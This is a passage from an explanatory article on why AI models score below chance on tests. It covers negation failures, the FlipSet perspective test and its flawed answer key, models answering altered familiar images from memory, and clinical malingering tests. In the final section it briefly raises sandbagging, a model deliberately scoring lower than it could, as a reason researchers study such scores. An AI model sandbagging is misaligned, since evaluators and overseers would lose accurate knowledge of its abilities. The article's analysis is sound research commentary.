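Molmo-1B appears to have responded to about a fifth of the negations and Qwen2-VL-72B to about three quarters. These estimates assume that a model is equally likely to respond to "not" whether or not it got the original question right, which may be false. Even without that assumption, the two scores limit how often a model switched away from a correct original answer. Molmo-1B got 19.3% of the original questions wrong, so those questions can account for at most 19.3 of the 32.2 points it scored on the negated versions.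 At least 12.9 points must come from questions it originally got right, so it switched on between 16% and 40% of those. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the range is 70% to 79%.

InstructBLIP-7B doesn't fit the formula. If it had ignored every "not", it would have scored 44.7% on the negated questions, but it scored 28.9%. A model that always picks one of two options, and picks the same one with and without "not", gets exactly one of the two versions right, so its two scores add up to 100%. InstructBLIP-7B's scores add up to 84.2%. Unusable answers to about 16% of the questions would be enough to explain the gap, but this is an inference from the two scores, not a finding of Zhang, Su and colleagues. There could be other causes, such as "not" drawing the model towards the lure on questions it had originally got wrong.

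Some model families did worse on negated questions at medium sizes than at small ones. Zhang, Su and colleagues attribute this, like the NeQA results, to knowledge growing before negation understanding catches up, but their figures give little support for that. From Cambrian-8B to Cambrian-13B, accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, while the negated score fell by more than five points. From LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy on the original questions rose by one point. By the formula, with n at 0.45, that gain should have lowered the negated score by about a tenth of a point, but the score fell by 7.6 points. In both families the larger model missed more negations, and greater knowledge contributed almost nothing to the drop.

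### Captions about absent objects

The effect is starker in CLIP, the caption-matching model. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark in which a model chooses among four captions for an image. The correct caption may mention an object that is present (affirmation), say that an object is absent (negation) or do both (hybrid). On images from VOC2007, a standard photo collection, CLIP got 82% of the affirmation items right and 3% of the negation items.

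One of the VOC2007 items shows why the score on negation items is so low. The photograph contains a motorbike but no person, and the options, in shortened form, are:

- No person (correct)
- A person but no motorbike
- A person
- No motorbike

A model that ignores "no" and "not" picks the caption whose objects best match the picture. The last caption mentions only a motorbike, which is in the picture, so it matches perfectly. The correct caption mentions only a person, who isn't in the picture, so it is one of the worst matches. On items like this, the correct caption is true because the object it names is absent, so such a model will almost never choose it.

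Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias, though the name is a little misleading. When the models made mistakes, they often chose a negative sentence that denied the presence of a clearly visible object, so the bias isn't a preference for "yes" or for positive sentences.

The total score does not show any of this. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) retested CLIP on VOC2007 and on COCO, another photo collection, and broke the scores down by the type of correct caption.

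| Correct caption | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Hybrid | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Negation | 6.8% | 3.3% |

CLIP scored 39.2% overall on COCO, well above the 25% expected by chance. That figure alone would suggest that CLIP was weak but had some grasp of the task. An appendix to the NegBench paper lists the same total as 16.3%, which would be below chance, but the main text and later tests give about 39%.

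In some other languages, even the total score is below chance. *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) translated the COCO items into six languages. CLIP scored 39.3% in English, 20.4% in Russian, 18.0% in Greek, 15.7% in Arabic and 11.8% in Tagalog. Negation probably caused the low score in Tagalog, because a correction that treats the denied part of a caption separately raised it to 50.7%. The same correction barely helped in Arabic or Russian, perhaps because it was tuned on English. But CLIP was also trained mostly on English, so it may have been choosing captions in those languages for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

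Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, designed a test on which a model that ignores "not" will almost always answer wrongly. Each of its 800 items shows an object with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". The object has three of the attributes and lacks the fourth, so only one caption is true. A model that ignores "not" will choose the caption whose attribute fits the object best, so it will be right only if it mistakes the missing attribute for the best fit.

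Five sizes of CLIP scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, about half the chance level. If they ignored every "not", they must have found a fitting attribute at least 86% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing, so their low scores come from fairly good recognition of attributes. GPT-4o's score of 22.2% is significantly below chance when tested alone, but not after correcting for the 19 models in the study. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 64.7%.

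### Why models learn to ignore "not"

People seldom mention what a picture doesn't show. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of images and captions from the web, contain a real negation about something visible, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. When they asked people to caption 100 photographs using COCO's standard instructions, two of the captions contained a negation. When the instructions asked for negations, 52 did. A model can therefore ignore "no" and "not" in ordinary captions and almost never make an error as a result.

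An experiment by Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, which varied how often negation appeared in the training text, supports this explanation. They trained small GPT-2 models on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good." A small share of these sentences had "does not suggest" instead. When that share was 0.01%, larger models did worse on negated sentences. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased, and at 1%, larger models did better. Training for three rounds instead of one had a similar effect to adding more negations.

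More examples of negation also helped CLIP. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained it further on millions of artificial captions that mentioned absent objects, its overall score on the COCO items rose from 39.2% to 47.3%. Training it instead on the same images with their ordinary captions lowered the score to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negations. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training with negated captions raised the score to 54.4%.

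### When "not" has an effect but the answer stays the same

The effect of "not" inside a language model varies in strength, whereas the mixture formula treats each negation as either registered or ignored. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, it compared the probabilities of two possible next words, one correct for each prompt.

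The models preferred the correct word on 92% to 97% of the original prompts, but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. The formula gives an n of roughly one half. Yet adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs.

Both results can be true because "not" may change the probabilities in the right direction, but by too little to change the answer. Suppose a model gives "frog" 100 times the probability of "dog" after the original prompt, and "not" makes this ratio 20 times smaller. "Frog" is still five times as likely, so the model gives the wrong answer even though "not" had a large effect. The higher the original ratio, the larger the effect has to be to change the answer. In these models, n measures how often "not" changes the answer, which is much less often than it has an effect.

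This could be one reason for the drops in the Cambrian and LLaVA families. If a larger model favours its original answers more strongly without being right more often, n can fall while q stays the same. Testing this would require the models' probabilities as well as their scores.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' later layers, which raised the probability of words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". When they stopped these layers from using most of the earlier words in the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model after seeing the results, so the true gain may be a little smaller. But switching off part of a model could hardly have helped if the information about "not" had been missing.

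### Open-ended questions and newer models

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still make this error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about facts, logic and images. They asked each question in its original form and with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. For the original questions that a model answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

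The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

These figures can't be compared with a chance level, because the questions are open-ended. A respondent who named a city at random would hardly ever say "Madrid" and so would almost always pass. Repeating the answer half of the time is therefore strong evidence of a systematic error, although 50% would be the chance level on a two-choice test. The scoring is lenient, since a new answer passes if it is different and of the right kind, even if it is false.

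Some of the repetition may occur because the questions are odd. Someone who reads "What is by no means the capital of India?" may suspect a mistake and answer "New Delhi" to be helpful, and a model trained to be helpful might do the same. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical or ambiguous questions, but the remaining ones can still be strange.

On average across the six open models, a model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in that answer, though the strength of this pattern varied by model. A respondent who used knowledge of the answer to rule it out should show the opposite pattern, because being sure that Madrid is the capital makes Madrid easier to exclude. The result also means n is probably lower on items a model knows well, contrary to the simplest version of the mixture formula.

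To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the inside of four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one word of the prompt to another, and individual neurons. In the Spain example, "not" has three effects:

- Heads that help to retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
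- Certain neurons raise the probability of a favourite answer in that category, such as "Paris".

None of these steps reliably checks which answer the model has to exclude. The method works if the push away from "Madrid" is strong enough and the model's favourite answer is some other city, but otherwise it tends to fail.

The failures partly fit this account. When the model changed its answer, one important head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated itself, the figure fell only from 38% to 17%. The mechanism was therefore active in the failures, but weaker. Strengthening it also changed some answers. On questions where Gemma had always repeated itself, doubling the effect of 256 selected neurons reduced repetition to 59%.

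However, more than half of those failures persisted after the change, so the mechanism doesn't fully explain them. The link with confidence is also unexplained. If confident answers are hard to change because the model retrieves them more strongly, the heads that Yoon and colleagues studied should have given the original answer more support in the failures. The researchers found no sign of this in any of the four models.

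Training can greatly reduce the error, but some methods do so by creating a new bias. After Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma on negated questions paired with suitable alternative answers, it changed its answer on 97% of new questions from the same source, up from 58%, largely by repeating the same few answers. The rate of change rose from 53% to 95% where its most frequent answer differed from the original one, but fell from 34% to 19% where the two were the same. Another method, which pushed the model harder away from answers it was more confident about, raised the rates in both groups, to 67% and 40% respectively.

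## Vision tests: answering from the camera's view or from memory

Vision tests can contain lures as predictable as those in negation tests. A model may answer from the camera's view when the question asks what someone else sees, or from memory of a familiar object when the picture shows something different. FlipSet, the test with the monkey and the card, was designed to detect the first error.

### The FlipSet scores

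Wang and colleagues gave FlipSet, on which chance is 25%, to 103 publicly available vision-language models. The mean score was 8.96%, the median 5.36% and the best 33.9%. Ninety-four models (91.3%) scored below chance. At least half the models also scored below 7.1%, the strict cut-off that allows for a model repeating one choice in all 12 option orders, so bad luck isn't a plausible explanation for their scores.

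The wrong answers show where the models went instead.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Share of distractor choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.0% | – |
| Egocentric (the string the camera shows) | 75.9% | 84.8% |
| Confusable (looks like the correct answer) | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Random (unrelated) | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Unusable | 1.6% | – |

Egocentric answers make up about 83% of the wrong answers, more than the three quarters reported in the paper's abstract. The five shares in the middle column add up to 100%, so the 75.9% is a share of all answers, including the correct ones. The entropy of the distractor choices is about 0.76 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.7 distractors. An even spread over all three would give 1.58 bits.

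Some of the egocentric answers come from a preference for option A. According to the appendix, each type of answer appears equally often in each position, but the list of the 12 orders contradicts this. Although the correct answer is balanced, the camera's string is under A in six orders, under B in four, under C in two and never under D. A model that always answers "A" would therefore score 25% and give the egocentric answer 50% of the time, whatever the card said. Two of the models, Falcon and OmniLMM, have exactly these figures. The confusable option was also unusually popular in orders 7 to 9, the three orders that put it under A.

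A preference for "A" can't explain the main result, because always choosing the same position would give at most 50% egocentric answers. The five InternLM models averaged 1.4% correct and 97.3% egocentric, so they must have almost always chosen the answer that matched the camera's view, wherever it was listed. Other models behaved differently. NVLM, for example, was 31.0% correct and 24.7% egocentric, and shows no sign of this habit.

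Wang and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning often makes the bias worse. They support this with examples of written reasoning, which can show that the error survives reasoning but not how often reasoning causes it. In one example, DeepSeek-VL2 writes that the monkey is looking at the back of the card, then that "the number doesn't change", and selects the string as it appears from the camera.

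### Do the models fail to combine two skills?

The correct answer seems to require realising that the monkey sees something different and working out what the string looks like after a turn. To test these two skills separately, Wang and colleagues asked 24 of the models two simpler questions about the same photographs.

- **Different view:** Is the monkey seeing a different string from the one in the image? The options are "yes" and "no", and the models averaged 90.4%.
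- **Rotation:** What would the string be after a 180-degree rotation? The options are the same four as in the full task, and the models averaged 26.1%.

The same 24 models averaged 10.3% on the full task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have the component skills but can't combine them, and call this a compositional deficit.

The 90.4% is weak evidence of the skill it is meant to measure, because the correct answer is always "yes". A model that says "yes" to everything scores 100%, and 13 of the 24 models did so, including two very small versions of LLaVA-OneVision that scored only 8.3% on rotation. Gemma-3-12B scored 15.3%, perhaps because of a bias toward "no", yet it did better on the full task than the two other Gemma models. Without items whose correct answer is "no", we can't compute d′ to separate understanding from a bias toward one answer.

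The evidence on rotation is also weaker than the paper suggests. The text reports that 16 models score above 25% on rotation but not on the full task. The chart of individual scores shows only 11 models above 25% on rotation, and two of these also exceed 25% on the full task, leaving nine. The other 13 scored below 25% on rotation, some far below, such as Janus-Flow at 6.2%. Rotation questions don't involve anyone's viewpoint, so if these models were copying the visible string there too, "egocentric" is a misleading name for what they do.

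For models that can rotate some strings, a simpler account may be enough. Suppose a model can rotate the string on a share r of the items. When the question is only about rotation, it guesses among the four options on the rest:

rotation score = r + (1 − r)/4

In the full task, it still answers correctly on the items it can rotate, but on the rest it follows the lure and picks the camera's string:

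full-task score = r

Rearranging the first equation gives r = (rotation score − 0.25)/0.75, which should equal the score on the full task. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 50.5% on rotation, so r is 0.34, and it got 33.9% on the full task. By this account, the model was just as able to rotate when the question included the monkey. Its score fell because it copied on the items it couldn't rotate, instead of guessing and sometimes being right.

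The table applies the calculation to all 11 models that scored above 25% on rotation.

| Model | Rotation score | Predicted full-task score | Actual full-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.5% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 51.4% | 35.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 44.4% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 34.7% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 27.8% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
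| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (three versions) | 33.8–37.3% | 11.7–16.4% | 17.9–18.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.1% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.7% | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.5% | 38.0% | 7.4% |

Ten of the 11 predictions are within 10 points of the actual score. With only 28 separate items, misses of that size are unsurprising, and the near-perfect match for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is partly luck. The result also depends on how the model guesses. If it ruled out the unrotated string in the rotation task and guessed among the other three options, r would be 0.26 instead of 0.34.

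The calculation implies that a model should succeed on the same items in both tasks, and that nearly all of its errors in the full task should be egocentric. Item-level results could test both predictions. The published figures for whole families raise some doubt about the second. Across the three Qwen models, 28.8% of answers were neither correct nor egocentric, so at least one model often chose something else.

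The averages don't fit this account. A rotation average of 26.1% would predict a full-task average of 1.5%, but the actual average is 10.3%. However, the rotation average includes the 13 models below 25%, for which the formula gives a negative r. Those models can't have been guessing on the strings they couldn't rotate, so the account doesn't cover them.

Wang and colleagues compare scores on the full task with a different prediction and find that 22 of the 24 models fall short of it, with a median shortfall of 52.3%. Twenty-two models also fall short of the product of their scores on the two simpler questions, but this product counts lucky guesses on the rotation task as skill. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the product is 50.5%, and the apparent shortfall is almost exactly the number of guesses that would have been correct.

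That leaves Gemma-3-27B, which had the highest rotation score of the 24 models but got only 7.4% on the full task. Its scores are the best evidence for a failure to combine skills. Another possible explanation is that the correct answer to the full task isn't a rotation.

### What would the monkey see?

FlipSet is based on the familiar example of a 6 that looks like a 9 to someone across the table. The figure lies flat, so seeing it from the opposite side is like turning it by 180 degrees. In FlipSet, the card stands upright on the floor, with the camera in front of it and the monkey behind it, facing the back of the card, so moving from the camera's side to the monkey's doesn't turn the card upside down.

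The monkey would see a mirror image if the card were see-through, or a blank surface if it were opaque, as ordinary printed card is. Either view would match the answer key only by coincidence.

| On the card | Correct according to FlipSet | Through a see-through card |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18 (with the 1 reversed) |
| q | b | p |
| d | p | b |
| nod | pou | roughly "bon" |

The paper's main illustration uses "81", where the two readings agree, so the problem is easy to miss. One of the appendix's examples of faulty reasoning makes it clear. The card shows "q", and DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answers that it will look like "p" from the opposite side, which is what someone would see through a transparent card. Wang and colleagues mark this answer wrong and classify it as a confusable error.

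Even if every confusable answer were really correct, the mean would rise only from 8.96% to 17.25%, still below 25%. The camera's string is usually wrong for a see-through card too, so the faulty key doesn't cause the answers to concentrate on that string.

The available options affect how to interpret the concentration of answers. For "nod", they are "pou", "uop", "don" and "nod", which include neither the correct mirror image nor a suitable answer for a model that realised the card was opaque. A model forced to choose might reasonably take "What does the monkey see on the card?" as asking what is written on the card, and answer "nod". People might well do the same, but the paper describes no test with them.

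The answer key also complicates the comparison between the tasks. The key's answers to the rotation question are right, because that question explicitly asks for a 180-degree turn. A model that could rotate strings perfectly, and also understood that an upright card doesn't turn upside down when seen from behind, would score 100% on rotation and do badly on the full task. Gemma-3-27B's scores would fit this explanation as well as they fit a failure to combine skills, though they don't show that it reasoned this way.

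### Symbols on the floor

A test with a sounder answer key gives some of the same results. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show models a room from above, with a person and a symbol such as 6 or 9 on the floor. Here, someone facing the opposite way would see the symbol upside down. The person can face any direction, so the angle between the two views ranges from 0 to 180 degrees. An arrow marks the person's line of sight because models in pilot runs had trouble telling which way the person was facing.

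The table shows how often three OpenAI models correctly named the symbol as the person would see it.

| Angle between the views | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 82% | 31% | 45% |
| 45–90° | 51% | 28% | 28% |
| 90–135° | 21% | 34% | 32% |
| 135–180° | 7% | 54% | 57% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are consistent with a model that reports the camera's view. That rule gives the right answer when the two views nearly coincide and the wrong one when they are opposite, just as judging by resemblance succeeded on the easy animal pairs and failed on the hard ones. This test can show the pattern because it includes both kinds of item, whereas every FlipSet item has the two views on opposite sides.

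GPT-4o did better at naming the symbol from the opposite side. But when asked whether the symbol was to the person's left or right, it scored 78% when the person's view nearly matched the camera's and 19% when the two views were nearly opposite, far below the 50% expected by chance. A model can evidently answer from the camera's view on one question about a scene and not on another.

o4-mini and o3, which reason before they answer, were better at opposite views than at the angles in between. At 135–180°, o3 named the symbol correctly 72% of the time. Prunty and colleagues suspect a shortcut, such as swapping left and right whenever the person faces the viewer, which works only when the views are close to opposite. If so, a high score on a test made up entirely of 180-degree items, like FlipSet, could come from the shortcut and overstate the ability. Part of the dip could also come from misreading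 the person's direction, since the models were weakest at this when the person faced a corner.

A task that combined the questions was harder still. It placed two symbols on the floor, and the models had to say what the person saw on a given side. Both GPT-4o models fell from 75% at the smallest angles to 2% at the largest, while o3 and o4-mini fell to about 30%. *SpinBench*, another test of rotation and viewpoint, also found a strong egocentric bias among 43 models. People scored 91.2%.

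### Familiar things with one detail changed

Memory can draw a model toward a wrong answer as strongly as the camera's view can. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

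All five models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17.05%. For each question, Vo and colleagues had decided in advance which wrong answer would reflect the familiar version. On the altered pictures, 75.70% of answers matched that wrong answer and 7.25% were other errors, so the familiar answer accounts for about 91% of the mistakes. The table gives the results by task.

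| Task | Correct | Familiar answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% | 94.1% | 3.7% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 0.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 1.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 4.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 34.1% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% | 0.1% |

The patterned grids were new, so the models couldn't have remembered them. One cell in each grid breaks the pattern, and the "familiar" answer is the number of marks that cell would have if it followed the pattern in the rest of the grid.

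The 17.05% that the paper describes as counting accuracy includes the optical illusions, which are yes/no questions. Without them, the average for the six counting tasks is about 11.4%. The 50.9% score on the illusions is also misleading, because half of them are the well-known originals, on which memory gives the right answer. On the altered half, where the right answer is reversed, the models scored 23.7%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

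### Why counting has no chance level

The counting questions are open-ended, like the negated questions about capitals, so they have no 1/k chance level, and 17% can't be called below chance by comparing it with the 25% of a four-option test. The expected score of someone who doesn't look at the picture depends on which numbers that person tends to say.

The animal pictures make this easy to calculate. They show 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. If g(x) is how often a respondent answers x regardless of the picture, then:

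expected score = g(3) × 23/91 + g(5) × 68/91

Someone who guesses at random from 1 to 10 would score 10%. Always answering "five" would score 75%, and always answering "four" would score zero. All three strategies ignore the picture, and none of their scores is a better measure of chance than the others. Someone who recalls the normal number of legs for each animal would also score zero, because every picture shows one extra leg.

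The evidence for a systematic error therefore comes from two comparisons that don't use chance as the baseline. The same models got the unaltered pictures right, and their wrong answers on the altered ones nearly always matched a prediction made beforehand. Neither comparison would be enough alone. The models could get perfect scores on normal pumas from memory, without counting, and a count that is off by one will often match the familiar number because most of the alterations add or remove a single part.

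Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models correctly answered "yes" for all the original pictures, but they also answered "yes" for about 75% of the altered ones, scoring only 25.1% on that set. A fixed preference for "yes" would have produced the same rate of "yes" answers on both sets, so the models must sometimes have noticed the change. Their balanced accuracy was about 63%.

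### Removing the background

If recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer, hiding clues to its identity should raise accuracy. Vo and colleagues cut the animals and logos out of their surroundings and redrew the flags, boards and grids without most of their usual context. Accuracy more than doubled, from 17.05% to 38.14% (the abstract says "nearly doubles"), and familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

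The rest of the answers must have been other errors, which rose from about 7% to 27%. Familiar answers fell by roughly 41 points, with about half of that drop becoming correct answers and half becoming other errors. The background was drawing the models to the familiar answer, but removing it also showed that they often couldn't count the parts correctly. The change may have had other effects too, since the animals were cropped as well as cut out, and some redrawn images looked very different from the originals.

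As o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 used more reasoning, they gave fewer familiar answers, and their accuracy rose to at most about 40% before falling. This is a correlation, and the models may have reasoned longest on the hardest pictures. o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

### The same lure with four options

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, argue that the earlier pictures make it hard to tell whether a model is biased towards the familiar answer or just has trouble counting, partly because some contain large numbers of parts. Their set has 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts, such as a giraffe with one head and the same giraffe with five. They asked each question in an open-ended form and in a four-option form, which has a chance level of 25% and always includes both the correct count and the familiar one.

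Sixteen models averaged 91.6% correct on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones in the four-option form. On the altered pictures, they chose the familiar count 39.1% of the time and the other two wrong options a combined 11.4% of the time. The familiar count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random. The open-ended form gave similar results, with 46.8% of answers correct and 39.3% giving the familiar count.

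The mixture formula for lures shows why such a strong pull doesn't produce a below-chance score. If guesses spread evenly over the four options, the 11.4% of answers that went to the two other distractors implies that the models guessed on about 23% of the altered pictures. Under that assumption, they counted correctly on about 44% and followed the lure on about 33%. To score below 25%, they would have had to follow the lure more than three times as often as they counted correctly.

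Recent models still make the error. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored highest on the altered pictures. Within most model families, larger models did better. Vo and colleagues found the reverse for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, whose larger versions gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often.

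Models gave the familiar count more often for pictures with parts removed (64% to 67%) than for those with parts added (22% to 36%). Accuracy also varied by subject. For insects and other crawling creatures, 20% of answers were correct and 73% gave the familiar answer, averaged over both question forms. For buildings, 82% were correct.

People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, so the pictures are clear. The comparison somewhat favors people, because each human answer was a majority vote of 25 raters, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered and so knew what to expect. But telling the models that some images were altered and to count only what they saw raised their average by just 4.3 points.

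Other remedies had similarly small effects. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason first added 3.8. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognise the subject from the picture and don't need its name to recall the usual count.

Information about the altered part seems to reach the model even when its answer doesn't reflect it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of models' vision encoders, which turn images into numbers, and it was 95.26% accurate on the leg-counting task. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the relevant parts was 35.2% higher when it answered correctly. Artificially increasing that attention raised the average score of the 14 open models by 3.3 points. That gain is a best case,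 since they tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model.

Training on pictures without a familiar answer helped more, though mainly with the kind of object in the training set. Two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the animals with an extra leg in *VLMBias*, the set of altered pictures from Vo and colleagues. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained both models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the altered animals rose to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on logos, flags and the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

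## Whether a below-chance score shows hidden knowledge

Clinicians who suspect feigned memory loss take a below-chance score as a sign that the person remembers more than they admit. AI researchers have a similar interest in these scores because a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately scoring lower than it could.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind symptom validity tests is:

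1. A respondent who doesn't know the answers scores at chance.
2. This respondent scored reliably below chance.
3. The respondent's choices therefore carry information about the key.
4. The respondent therefore knows the key and is avoiding it.

The third step holds on a sound, balanced test, where choices unrelated to the key would score 1/k on average.

Inferring hidden knowledge from a below-chance score needs more evidence, because a tempting wrong answer can also lead a model to choose incorrectly. Models that copy the string shown on the FlipSet card or ignore the word "not" can score far below chance without any hidden knowledge of the correct answer.

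The first step is already weak because it assumes that someone who doesn't know the answers has nothing else to go on. A good symptom validity test makes this assumption true. In the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), published in 1996, the examinee looks at 50 drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Someone who had forgotten the drawings would have no reason to prefer the new ones, so a below-chance score is hard to explain without memory of the old ones. Even then, a person who misheard the instructions and pointed to the new drawing every time would score zero without feigning.

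On most AI benchmarks, ignorance can easily lead to a below-chance score, because benchmark writers usually design the wrong answers to tempt a respondent who doesn't know the right one.

### Specific but rare

*A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* traces symptom validity tests from psychophysics to work by Pankratz, Fausti and Peed in the mid-1970s. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient, first reported by Hiscock and Hiscock, who had to memorise a five-digit number and pick it from two options after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the two longer delays, apparently doing worse when the task looked harder.

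In 1999, Slick, Sherman and Iverson published what became the most widely used criteria for feigned cognitive impairment. They reserved the category "definite" for people who scored significantly below chance on a forced-choice test, and they expected many feigners to do so. In *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment*, Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020) reported that this rule misses many feigners, perhaps most. They dropped the category, partly because it made other strong evidence of feigning look uncertain. A significantly below-chance score still counts for more than an ordinary failure, because one is enough to meet their test-based criterion for an invalid performance, while ordinary failures must occur on at least two tests.

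Laboratory studies suggest why people who feign often don't score below chance. According to Orthey and colleagues, between 40% and 60% of people told to feign score low enough for these tests to detect, while the tests classify about 95% of genuine performances correctly. When researchers ask the feigners what they did, about 40% describe avoiding the right answers. Another 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing.

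Suppose that 40% of the people at a clinic feign impairment, that half of the feigners score below chance, and that 5% of everyone else does. A below-chance score then raises the probability that a person is feigning from 40% to 87%, while any other score lowers it only to 26%. In practice the drop may be even smaller, because very few patients who fail validity tests score significantly below chance, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurocognitive impairment*.

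Clinicians testing for feigned memory loss usually apply a less demanding cut-off than a score significantly below chance. Genuine patients tend to do well on the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) because it is easier than it looks, so a score can be suspiciously low while still well above the 25 out of 50 expected by chance. A score significantly below chance would have to be 18 or lower. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, the ordinary cut-off flagged 16 of 20 people who had been told to feign and none of the people who hadn't.

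A feigner who recognizes the test's purpose can pass either cut-off. Eight of those 20 feigners named the TOMM when asked whether any test was meant to detect feigning. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that the method depends on examinees believing the task is difficult. It also cites a survey in which 48% of US lawyers thought they should tell clients about psychological tests.

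How hard a test seems may also help explain why some tests produce more below-chance scores than others. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people, many of whom had reported brain injuries or chronic pain. The Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) produced the fewest below-chance scores. In the other two tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more than those that seemed easier. Using several tests also produced more below-chance results. Some of that increase would occur by luck, since a person who guessed on three independent tests would have about a 14% chance of scoring below a 5% cut-off at least once.

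To detect feigners who mix right and wrong answers, Orthey and colleagues looked at the order of the answers instead of the total score. In their study, 73 people used this strategy to feign red-green blindness over 100 trials. On the standard version of the test, the total score could not distinguish them from simulated guessers. The number of switches between right and wrong answers did better, because people trying to look random switch about 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing. This measure would correctly rank a randomly chosen feigner above a randomly chosen guesser 69% of the time.

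A clear below-chance score still doesn't establish a motive. Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021), in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, distinguish invalid performance from malingering, which also requires intent and an external reward such as compensation. They call tests like the TOMM performance validity tests and reserve the older name, symptom validity tests, for measures of exaggerated symptoms. Loring, Larrabee and colleagues, who reviewed the test results of 374 patients, included intent in their terminology by defining "intentional response distortion" as a below-chance score on the hard items of one performance validity test. They therefore assumed the fourth step of the argument instead of testing it.

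Item difficulty can provide further evidence. Orthey and colleagues cite a study by Frederick and Foster in which genuine performance declined towards chance as the items became harder. Feigners scored below chance on easy items and closer to chance on hard ones, as expected if they could avoid only the answers they knew. This pattern is less conclusive for AI models, because a model that ignores "not" also does worst on the questions it would answer best without the negation.

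### How much a wrong answer reveals

Switching every answer turns a score of 20% into 80% only when there are two options. In general, if a is the respondent's score and someone picks at random among the options the respondent did not choose, then:

expected score = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

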